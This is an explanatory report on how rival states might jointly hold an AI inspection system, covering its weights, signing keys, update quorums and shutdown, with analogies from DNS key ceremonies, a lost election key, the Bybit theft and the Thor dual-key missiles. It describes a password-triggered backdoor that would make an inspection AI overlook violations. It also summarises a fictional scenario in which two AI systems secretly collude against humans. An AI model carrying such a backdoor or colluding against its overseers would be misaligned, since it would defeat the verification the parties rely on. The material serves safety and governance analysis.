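# Joint custody of an inspection AI: who holds its weights, its updates and its off switch

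## What a jointly held inspection AI is, and what there is to hold

An inspection AI is an AI system that two or more states rely on to check compliance with an agreement between them. It might test a state's military AI models for forbidden abilities, search a data centre's records, or watch video from a weapons site. Each state usually sends its own human inspectors to do such work, but an inspection AI would be a single system working for rival states at the same time. Before they could rely on it, they would have to agree on who keeps it, who may change it and who may switch it off. One answer is joint custody, under which no state bound by the agreement can copy, change or run the system alone.

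As far as is publicly known, nobody has built a jointly held inspection AI. The available evidence comes from written proposals for AI treaties, experiments on retrained AI models, and older arrangements between rivals or wary allies, such as the missiles in Britain that needed both an American and a British key.

### A proposal and a story

Scher and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, put forward the simplest version of the idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They consider two governments that want to test each other's AI models. Besides asking a model questions, a serious tester may have to repeat experiments, train the model further to bring out abilities it would not otherwise show, and work on it directly so that nobody can tamper with the result. A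 government would hesitate to give officials of a foreign power that much access. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that the two countries jointly design an "evaluations bot", which would go into a data centre that both sides trust, probe the model there, and send out only a result that reveals nothing sensitive. Because both countries helped design the bot, each could believe that it is good enough at the job and has no hidden instruction to leak that country's secrets.

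The paper's entry on the bot is short and hedged. It says the idea depends on whether anyone can make such a system competent, trustworthy and robust against adversaries, and that the parties may not be able to trust a model capable enough for a given task. The system would also need better resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model break its rules. In November 2024 the paper gave a rough estimate of one to four years of development for AI systems that work on secret data and release only a harmless result, and one to six years for the mutually trusted data centre.

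Joint design also settles only the bot's first version. A model in service for years will need changes, and after each one the parties will have to decide again whether to trust it.

AI 2027, a fictional scenario about an AI race between the United States and China, takes joint design much further. In one of its endings, the two countries stop an arms build-up in 2029 by agreeing to replace their rival superintelligent AI systems with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The rival systems design the successor and its hardware together, and the United States replaces its old chips under international monitoring. The deal is a sham because the two systems had already struck a bargain against the humans, and Consensus-1 inherits the distorted aims of both.

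A commentary box beside the story defends the general idea by arguing that if engineers can one day make a superintelligence follow a specification, they can make it follow a treaty. It adds that a country defecting when the replacement is 30 per cent complete would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty-bound model, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. The box acknowledges that nobody could build such a system today.

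Since this is fiction, it isn't evidence of how such a deal would go, but it helps define the subject. Consensus-1 replaces the parties' own systems and enforces the deal, whereas an inspection AI only reports. The monitors in the story watch chips, but the fault is in the model. Custody rules can keep a model as it was when both sides accepted it, but they don't address any fault it already had.

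### What there is to hold

A missile is in one place, where a guard can stand next to it, but joint custody of an inspection AI covers at least seven things that can be controlled separately: the weights, the instructions and tools, the hardware, the signing keys, the logs, the power to update the AI and the power to stop it. A party that controls any one of these may be able to bypass the controls on the others.

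The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. They are stored in a file, and whoever copies the file has the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart describe one way to keep any single party from holding the whole file. One party's data centre holds some of the weights, another's holds the rest, and the model runs only when both do their share of the computation. They propose this as a way to know when a model is running; using it for joint custody is an extension. The method fails if a party can rebuild the missing part, for instance by training a substitute that imitates it, so each party's part must be hard for the other to reconstruct.

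The parties can use a hash to check whether the weights have changed. A hash is a short string of characters that a publicly known method computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a file with one altered number gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. Two states could each write down the hash on the day they accept the model and compare it with a newly computed one on every later visit. A mismatch would show that the weights had changed, but not what the change does.

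An unchanged hash of the weights is not enough either, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. The instructions are the standing text that sets the task, including what counts as a violation. The tools are the programs and data feeds that the model can use. A party could weaken the inspection without touching the weights by raising the threshold for an alarm or cutting off one of five cameras.

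The hardware will often be on the territory of the host, the party whose site, weapon or AI system the others are inspecting, and the host's engineers could have years alone with it. Two technologies are meant to help protect it. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides its data from the machine's owner. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code or model it is running, which a distant party can check against what it agreed to. Anthropic, a British government institute and the non-profit OpenMined have tried an enclave on an AI model. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not hold out against a well-resourced state. An attacker who extracts the secret key inside a chip can forge its attestations.

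Each side also needs its own check on the instrument. The host wants certification, a check that the instrument will not leak the host's secrets. The inspecting party wants authentication, a check that the instrument measures truthfully and that nobody has altered it. These aims conflict because the more freely one side can open the instrument, the more the other has to worry about what that side did to it.

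Signing keys determine which software counts as genuine. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. Software companies sign their updates this way, and a computer with a safeguard called secure boot will start only with software that a trusted authority has signed. Whoever holds the private key for an inspection AI can therefore pass off any software as the agreed version.

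The usual remedy is to divide the key. A key share is one of several pieces of a secret key, and the quorum, written "k of n", is the number k of the n holders who must act together. In a simple two-of-three example, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of the three holders has a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points fix the line, so any two holders can recover the secret. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one holder alone learns nothing about the secret. Alternatively, each party can keep a whole key of its own, and the device requires several signatures before it accepts anything. An approver is a party whose signature an update needs.

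A quorum among states differs from a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together. Both people may work for the same government, in which case the rule guards against a rogue employee but does not protect a foreign government.

The logs record what the inspection AI examined, what it concluded, and who opened the machine and when. They provide continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors vouch for what happened between visits. Deciding who holds them is awkward because a host that keeps the only copy can edit it, but a foreign party that takes a copy home may also take the host's secrets.

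Somebody must have the power to update the inspection AI, since models have faults and agreements change. An update is any agreed change to its weights, instructions, tools or firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware). Proposals already exist for rules on updating AI chips under a treaty. Retraining, which changes the weights through further training, is the difficult kind of update because it may change a very large number of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights what the model has learned. It could leave a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a system misbehave when a chosen signal appears. Scher and Thiergart discuss a developer who trains a model to ignore its rules whenever it sees a certain password. An inspection AI with a backdoor like that could pass every joint test, then overlook a violation in any file that contained the password. Scher and Thiergart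 also consider attackers who would spend more than the original training cost to get around a safeguard, if they could do it in secret.

The last item is the power to stop the system. The obvious form is a physical switch, but a party can get the same effect by withholding something the system needs, such as its part of a divided model. A designer may also build in lockdown, a state in which the device refuses to work because its authorisation has lapsed, so that a party can stop it by doing nothing. Escrow can reduce the harm from a stoppage. The parties deposit a copy of the weights or the keys with a holder who may release it only on agreed conditions, for example when one of them has walked out. Scher and Thiergart use "cryptographic escrow" differently, to mean that a state hands over an encrypted declaration at the start and decrypts it piece by piece as talks go on, so that it cannot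 alter the declaration in the meantime.

### Four harms, and a conflict between two of them

Custody rules guard against four harms: theft, secret alteration, blocked repair and sudden withdrawal. A party that stole a copy of the inspection AI could privately try thousands of ways to hide a violation from it until one worked. Secret alteration is worse in one respect, because the victim goes on trusting the reports. The altered system might miss one side's violations, or it might smuggle out the host's secrets inside harmless-looking results. Blocked repair leaves a known fault in place because someone whose consent is required withholds it. In a sudden withdrawal, a party or a supplier takes away its keys, hardware or consent, and the others can no longer monitor what they were watching, perhaps when they most want to.

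A rule meant to stop either party from tampering with an inspection AI can make it easier for either to block a needed repair. Suppose two parties, A and B, must both sign every update, because neither would accept a system that the other could alter alone. A discovers that the AI overlooks a certain way of disguising a forbidden training run, and prepares a repair. B refuses to sign, saying the repair may contain a backdoor. B may be hiding just such a run or may be honestly worried, and A has no easy way to tell. If the parties require only one signature, A can make the repair at once, but either party can also slip in a backdoor.

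The parties want no single dishonest approver to be able to push an update through or block one. With n approvers and a quorum of k, it takes k approvals to pass an update and n − k + 1 refusals to block it. Both numbers must be at least 2, so k must be between 2 and n − 1, which is possible only if n is 3 or more. Two states on their own cannot meet these conditions, however they word the rule. Three approvers with a quorum of two can, as long as the third is independent of the other two and no two of them collude.

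### How unusual a shared inspector would be

Agreements between two states have seldom had a third body of that kind. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), written in an online research sprint at Uppsala University, sorts 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms control agreements, dating from 1959 to 2015, by who does the inspecting. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 have the parties inspect each other. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53 per cent do the same, 26 per cent use a body that the treaty set up, and 21 per cent use an outside body.

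Institutions are more common where there is an accusation to settle. They account for 21 per cent of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which follow when one party doubts another. Chennery and colleagues take this to suggest that an institution's credibility matters in adversarial cases. Thirteen is a small number, and a count of mechanisms does not show how well any of them worked. Still, the bilateral figure is so lopsided that it probably reflects what two rivals will accept. Each has usually trusted its own people and instruments. A jointly held AI would require them to give that up, and it fits none of the three categories very well. It is closest to a treaty body, but an institution with a staff and a reputation would still have to be built around it.

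Experts could also independently check the older instruments' readings. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, and allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that such checks work because trained experts can validate a physical measurement against an objective standard. They find no equivalent for AI, because research into what goes on inside a model has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, are writing about the military systems that a treaty would limit. The same gap would affect states that adopted an inspection AI because they could not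 see into each other's models, since they could not fully examine how the inspection AI reached its findings.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The treaties that produced most of this experience are in poor shape. New START, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model of arms control to three nuclear peers. It sees more promise in measures that address AI and nuclear weapons together, partly because concern about AI has given governments a new reason to talk.

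The United States and China have started to do so. Their teams held a first exchange on AI in September 2026, alongside trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After President Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that neither provides for verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than arms control.

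Little in the plans for the next round would change that. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report that quotes his speech. Such testing is related to the work an inspection AI would do, but sharing a method is a much smaller step than letting a rival apply it. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people close to the negotiations, lists risk grades, incident-reporting rules and a wider AI governance framework as the likely topics, but not verification. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

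A second summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced a promise that would need checking. By Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the Chinese state news agency's more general version, in which Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained in public how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because a command system can look the same from outside whether or not a person has the final word.

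It is unconfirmed whether the exchange planned for November took place. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month.

The same day, the Safe AI Forum published a paper on what the two countries could verify if they chose to. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how general goals for AI can become specific claims that another state can check. They survey what they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take further research, testing and work with the authorities and companies concerned.

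## The internet's root signing key, and two shared keys that failed

Since 2010, network operators around the world have relied on a jointly guarded signing key that protects the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns internet names into the numerical addresses computers need. The guardians' written rules show what it takes to divide a key and keep it in use for years, although the guardians are not hostile states and they guard a number rather than an AI model. Two other shared keys failed in 2025. In one case a holder lost his part, and in the other the holders signed something different from what their screens showed.

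### What the root key signs

A forged DNS answer could send a bank's customers to a thief's computer. A set of extensions called DNSSEC guards against this with digital signatures. According to ICANN (2026), the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, DNSSEC lets a system verify that an answer is genuine and that nobody changed it on the way. The signatures are checked by resolvers, the computers that internet providers and companies run to look up names for their users. A resolver that checks signatures has to trust some key from the start. That key is the root key, formally the root zone key signing key, and every such resolver has a copy of its public half.

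Verisign, an American company, maintains the root zone, the top level of the directory, and signs its contents with its own keys. The root key signs the list of currently valid keys, including Verisign's. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign prepares a request file a month or two before each signing, with the public keys for the next calendar quarter, and sends it to the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), a function of ICANN. Verisign therefore cannot approve its own keys. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the operator, an ICANN affiliate, may use the private root key only to sign the list of valid keys or to prove that it has the root key.

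### A key ceremony

The signing takes place about four times a year at an event called a key ceremony, alternately in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Ondřej Filip's slides for Czech and Slovak network operators show that each site has a safe room inside the ceremony room, two safes inside the safe room, and deposit boxes inside the safes. One safe holds the hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store the key and do the signing internally. The other holds the smart cards that activate them.

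IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists about a dozen people who have to attend a ceremony. An administrator performs most of the steps from a script, and an internal witness checks each step and records any departure from the script. A second administrator and a second witness stay in the ceremony room when the first pair enter the safe room, so nobody is ever alone in either room. Two more people open the safes. An outside auditor and a representative of Verisign also attend.

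These staff rules require two people, but on their own they would leave the key entirely with the operator. The cryptographic officers are outside volunteers from the internet's technical community. Each site has seven, and any three can activate the key. They must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, the operator or Verisign, and enough of them must stay in the room while the module is active. The operator tries to have four attend in case one cannot do the job.

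Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), each officer's smart card stays at the site in a deposit box, which opens only with the officer's own metal key and a guard key that the administrator holds. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the key holders says the job also involves watching the whole process and checking the seals and serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags that hold the equipment. All the cards use the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes. The protection comes from the boxes, the cards and the people watching, so a secret PIN would add little and could be forgotten.

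A different group of seven can help rebuild the key after a disaster. Each site keeps encrypted backups of the root key. The operator has split the key that decrypts them into seven shares, and any five are enough to reconstruct it. Five holders could not use the root key by themselves because the backups never leave the secure sites. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

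The operator broadcasts the ceremonies live, and members of the public and journalists can attend as witnesses. IANA's page for a February 2025 ceremony, *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, has the archived broadcast, and the formal audit footage is also available. The holders' names and countries are public. IANA (2026) reported that outside auditors have examined the system sixteen times in a row without recording an exception.

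All this makes it hard to use the key in secret, but it does not give the officers a veto. Signatures last no more than 21 days, and the operator normally prepares them no more than 180 days ahead, so if the ceremonies stopped, resolvers would eventually run out of valid signatures, which would be a form of lockdown. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows the operator to ask the officers to send their metal keys if they cannot attend in time. Failing that, the operator may film itself drilling open the deposit boxes, have witnesses attest to it, and sign without the officers. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the operator also changed its policy so that it could make signatures further ahead and hold them back until needed, if Verisign agreed.

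This is a sensible choice for a public service that must not stop, but two rival states would probably find it harder to accept. Both sites are in the United States, and a foreign officer who objected to the drilling could do little beyond telling the world about it. If an inspection AI sat in the host's data centre under similar rules, the other party would know that the host had broken in but could not have prevented it.

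### Replacing the key

The operator aims to replace the root key every three years, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Replacement is awkward because resolvers worldwide hold the old public key, and nobody can order their owners to update them. So the operator publishes the new key in the root zone, signed with the old one, and a resolver that has seen it there for 30 days can start trusting it automatically. After a long overlap, the operator starts signing with the new key, and a few months later it revokes the old one.

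ICANN planned the first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it for a year amid doubts that enough resolvers had picked up the new key. It made the switch on 11 October 2018. Four days later it reported only minor disruption, according to *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* in the German newsletter Domain Brief.

The second replacement took eight years rather than three. In a July 2026 post, ICANN blames the pandemic, which forced people to attend ceremonies remotely for a time, and a change to new hardware security modules. The operator generated a successor in April 2023 but abandoned it, and made another for the new equipment a year later. It published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before the key was due to start signing. By July 2026, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted it.

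The switch went ahead on schedule on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the replacement was complete and that ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief found a few cases. One administrator said mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, and messages had piled up. A router owner found that its firmware recognised only the old key. The operator will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March, according to IANA's published schedule.

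Because the new key spends about two years on standby, the operator has a successor ready if it needs to retire the current key early. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers the theft of equipment, a broken algorithm and the failure of every backup. States could likewise test and accept a second version of their inspection AI in advance and keep it in storage. The spare would help only if it did not have the same fault as the version in use.

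Keys are much easier to replace than models. Any properly generated key can do the old one's job, so the operator can discard one at the first doubt. If it loses track of any of the media carrying a new key between the sites, its rules require it to treat that key as compromised and never put it into service. States could adopt the same rule for the weights of an inspection AI, but training a replacement would take time and money. The new model would also not behave exactly like the old one, so the parties would have to test it and agree on it again.

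### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for people who study codes and encryption, held an online election in 2025 with a voting system called Helios. Helios keeps the ballots encrypted until a group of trustees jointly decrypt the result. The three members of the election committee served as trustees, and each held part of the key. The association required all three parts for decryption so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome.

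One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part of the key and could not recover it. In *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the security writer Schneier quotes the association, which blamed "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association could not decrypt the result and had to start a new election. heise online's *WTF* remarks that a group of professional cryptographers had evidently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election Results* reports that the association then changed its rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt a result, and that Yung resigned and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

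The voters could vote again, but if two states lose the key to an encrypted log of what happened at a weapons site on a certain day, they cannot repeat those events to replace the log.

The association also had no reason to doubt that the loss was an accident. But a state that wanted to stop an inspection could claim to have lost its share, and a rival state could not tell whether that was true. A yearly check like the one for the root key's recovery shares would catch many accidental losses in time for the parties to make new shares, but a party could still falsely claim a loss the day after the check.

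### Genuine signatures on a false transfer

At Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, all the keys were present and the authorised people used them. Thieves still took roughly $1.5 billion on or about 21 February 2025, a theft that the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes to North Korea. Bybit's employees had meant to approve a routine transfer. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that their screens showed what looked like a legitimate transaction with the right destination, and that they noticed the problem only after the money had gone.

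Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the sum stolen at $1.46 billion and reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the separate hardware device. The compromise appears to have begun at the supplier of the signing software, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

Requiring several people to sign protects against one dishonest or careless signer, but it does much less when they all rely on the same screen. Every signature at Bybit was genuine, but the transfer the signers approved was not the one they thought they were approving. A fourth or fifth signer looking at the same display would probably have signed too.

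The root key ceremony leaves less room for such a mistake. The operator authenticates Verisign's request, and staff check that its hash matches before they sign, in front of a Verisign representative, an auditor and a camera. The request also has a narrow purpose and a fixed form. The officers still rely on Verisign to include the right keys, but they have a good idea of what a signature will do.

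Two states that had to approve an update to an inspection AI could close part of the gap by comparing hashes, so that each knew it was signing the same file it had tested on its own computers, but they still might not know what the file does. A person can read the amount and destination of a transfer, so an accurate display would have been enough to save Bybit's money, whereas a signer would learn almost nothing from an accurate display of a retrained model's weights. The proposals to require several signatures on updates to treaty-bound AI chips have the same problem whenever the approvers cannot work out what an update will do.

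### The arithmetic of losing and stealing

Suppose that each of three holders has a 2 per cent chance of losing their share over some period, and that the losses are independent. A 3-of-3 key is lost if any share is lost, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. A 2-of-3 key is lost only if at least two shares are lost, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12 per cent. On these figures, the IACR's new rule makes losing an election's key about fifty times less likely.

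The comparison reverses if 2 per cent is the chance that a thief steals any one share. To use a 3-of-3 key, the thief needs all three shares, and the chance of getting them is 0.0008 per cent, or one in 125,000. A 2-of-3 key takes only two, and the chance is 0.12 per cent, almost 150 times as high. A thief needs k of the n shares to use a key, and the holders lose the key permanently when n − k + 1 shares are gone. Likewise, it takes k holders to pass an update and n − k + 1 to block one.

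| Quorum | Chance that the holders lose the key | Chance that a thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 2 of 2 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 5.88% | 0.0008% |
| 3 of 7 | under 0.00001% | 0.026% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.026% | under 0.00001% |

The last two rows mirror each other and have the same quorums as the root key, but they leave out the safes, cameras and guards. The operator uses the looser quorum for routine signing, where absence is the everyday problem, and the stricter one for rebuilding the key, which should almost never happen. Both do better than 2 of 3 on both counts because they have more holders.

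The table's figures hold only if the holders fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single event that destroys every share at once, such as a fault in a storage device that all the holders bought from the same supplier. The chance of losing a 2-of-3 key then rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and adding more holders with the same device would not bring it below 1 per cent. The signers at Bybit shared this kind of weakness. An inspection AI would have it too if its approvers all used one company's software to examine updates.

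### Two parties, or three

Two parties that want equal rights over a key have only two options. A 1-of-2 quorum lets either party act alone, and a 2-of-2 quorum, the principle behind the dual-key missiles in Britain, lets either block the other. Cutting the key into more pieces doesn't add a third option. If A and B hold two pieces each, a quorum of two lets each act alone, and a quorum of three or four lets each block the other.

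Extra pieces help against accidents. Suppose that A and B must both act, but each divides its own half among three officials, any two of whom can use it. With the same 2 per cent chance of loss per official, the parties lose the key 0.24 per cent of the time instead of 3.96 per cent. An outside thief would also need two officials' pieces from each state instead of one. Two rivals can therefore largely avoid the accidental key loss that the IACR suffered, without involving a third party. They cannot prevent deliberate refusal this way, because each side's officials all answer to their own government.

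They could also set different rules for different actions, as the root key's operator does. Changing the inspection AI might require both parties' signatures, while either party could switch it off alone. That would limit the damage from a suspected backdoor, but it would also let either party withdraw suddenly without the other's consent.

With a third holder, C, and a quorum of 2 of 3, A and C can go ahead if B loses its share or refuses a repair. But they can also make a change that B opposes for good reason. Each state would have to be confident that C would not side with the other, and bilateral arms control agreements have rarely had a body that both sides trusted in this way. The root key's volunteers are independent of ICANN and Verisign, but a rival government might care more about their nationality. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists twelve reserves, five of them American.

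C would need technical ability as well as independence. When A says a repair is urgent and B says it hides a backdoor, C's signature decides the matter. If C can only read A's description of the update and check that the hash matches, it knows no more about what it is approving than the signers at Bybit did.

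## The dual-key missiles in Britain, 1958 to 1963

From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States applied a 2-of-2 rule to Thor nuclear missiles in eastern England. Launching one took two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. As allies, the two countries had an easier task than two rivals would have with an inspection AI, but neither government was willing to leave the launch decision to the other.

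### British missiles, American warheads

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American government wanted to base missiles in Europe quickly. The Labour opposition was criticising the British government over how much control it had of American nuclear operations in Britain. According to the historians Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, the government asked for wording that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over some of the missiles. In late January 1958 the negotiators drafted a dual-key procedure.

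The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) contains the agreement that Britain and the United States signed that February. Britain would own the missiles and British crews would operate them, but the United States would keep ownership, custody and control of the warheads, as American law required. The two governments would decide jointly whether to launch, though the agreement does not mention keys. It would last at least five years, after which either side could end it with six months' notice.

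Britain had 60 Thors in place by April 1960, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) says the two leaders would reach the joint decision by speaking to each other personally. *A matter of joint decision*, a historical study of the origins of these procedures, says successive leaders updated and reaffirmed them.

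Orders would then go down two separate chains that met only at the missile squadrons, one through the American Strategic Air Command and the other through the British Air Ministry and Bomber Command. A false order in one chain would not have reached both officers, a protection that the signers at Bybit lacked.

The countdown took about 15 minutes. The crew checked the equipment and the target, raised the missile, fuelled it and switched it to internal power. In the last phase the officers received authenticated launch codes and turned their keys. The British key started the launch and the American key armed the warhead.

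### What the keys left out

In Hansard (1959), the official record of Parliament, an MP asked whether anyone could recall a missile launched in error or blow it up in mid-air. George Ward, the air minister, replied that the procedures made such a launch impossible, so the question did not arise.

The following year a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force began correcting the fault in every missile. Another launch officer told Twigge and Scott that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system. The historians believe that the risk of an accidental launch had gone by October 1962.

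The location of the warheads created a more lasting weakness. The original plan was to store them apart from the missiles and fit them only in a crisis. Fitting them would have taken 57 hours from the central store at Lakenheath, or 24 hours from the main bases, whereas a missile with its warhead fitted could be ready in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the governments decided to fit the warheads permanently. A memorandum to the US Secretary of State objected that this strained the meaning of American custody. If the only real American control was one of two firing keys, the ally with the other key could claim custody too.

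Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles during a crisis, though they have no evidence that any crew considered it. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in the launch procedure. The two keys gave the governments equal rights, but Britain had the missiles, the sites and nearly all the people. A host that kept an inspection AI in its own data centre would have a similar advantage over a foreign party whose only safeguard was an official with a key.

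The keys also didn't control preparations for launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. Running an inspection AI also takes preparation, such as loading the weights or connecting a camera. A rule that both parties must agree before the AI runs doesn't settle who may prepare it.

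In 1983 Britain was about to accept American cruise missiles under an older understanding on joint decisions, with no key of its own, so it would have to rely on an American promise. In a February debate, the MP David Penhaligon wanted the prime minister to have "a physical 'No'" (Hansard, 1983). A minister's written answer explained that Thor had dual control because Britain owned the missiles and the United States owned the warheads, whereas the Americans would own and operate the cruise missiles themselves (Hansard, 1983). When the government told the House of Lords that the understanding was perfectly satisfactory, Lord Gladwyn asked whether the Americans could not, in the last resort, still fire without British consent (Hansard, 1983). Two states that share an inspection AI could likewise promise never to alter it alone, but each could rely on that promise only as far as it could prevent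 or detect a breach.

### From keys to coded locks

Britain was one of several countries with American warheads on their soil, and members of the US Congress had begun to worry about the warheads in all of them. In February 1961 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent President Kennedy a study of nuclear weapons in NATO. At a later committee hearing, its chairman recalled that the United States had "technical custody" of the weapons at the NATO bases he had visited, as the law required, but that the visit had left him concerned. In 1962, American custodians at some allied air bases kept account of the weapons but did not control who entered the fenced areas, and they relied on local troops to deal with intruders.

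The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that officials told the committee in May 1962 about Kennedy's decision to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. That month, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed a technical safeguard. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* quotes him describing an electromechanical lock that would keep the weapon from working until it received a preset numerical code. He set out five programmes, one of which covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and some other weapons.

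Kennedy chose the fifth. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* of 6 June 1962 committed the United States to buying the devices, which became known as permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million. The Joint Committee supported the locks but feared that the government might install them in every weapon system before anyone had experience of using them. Thor, which was outside the NATO command and close to retirement, never received them.

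The locks meant that using a weapon required a code. An American officer's key was at the base, where anyone who overpowered him could take it, but a code could be kept far away until the American government decided to release it. Someone who seized the weapon and everyone guarding it would still not have the code. The locks could not prevent theft, and they strengthened only the American veto, giving allies no new power to prevent an American launch.

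The parties to an inspection AI could do something similar by keeping the encrypted weights on the host's site and part of the decryption key abroad. The host could then seize the disk but not read it. However, a warhead needs its code only once, whereas an AI needs decrypted weights for as long as it runs, so the enclave has to protect them inside the host's building for that whole time.

### Stopping a missile force

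A launch required both officers to turn their keys, so either could prevent it by refusing. Nobody could stop a missile after launch, as the MP's question in 1959 implied. The governments could, however, take the whole force out of service, temporarily or permanently.

On 26 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban crisis, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan offered Kennedy the immobilisation of the Thors under United Nations supervision while the powers negotiated over the missiles in Cuba. He wanted to help the Soviet Union save face. British experts thought that both sides could take their missiles off the launch ramps and store them separately under cover, so that inspectors would need to check only the ramps. This would add little to the four to eight hours normally needed to ready missiles for firing. Twigge and Scott found no sign that Kennedy was interested, and the crisis ended without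 it. The plan was still a sensible way to arrange a temporary stop, because outsiders could have verified the stop and either side could have reversed it within hours.

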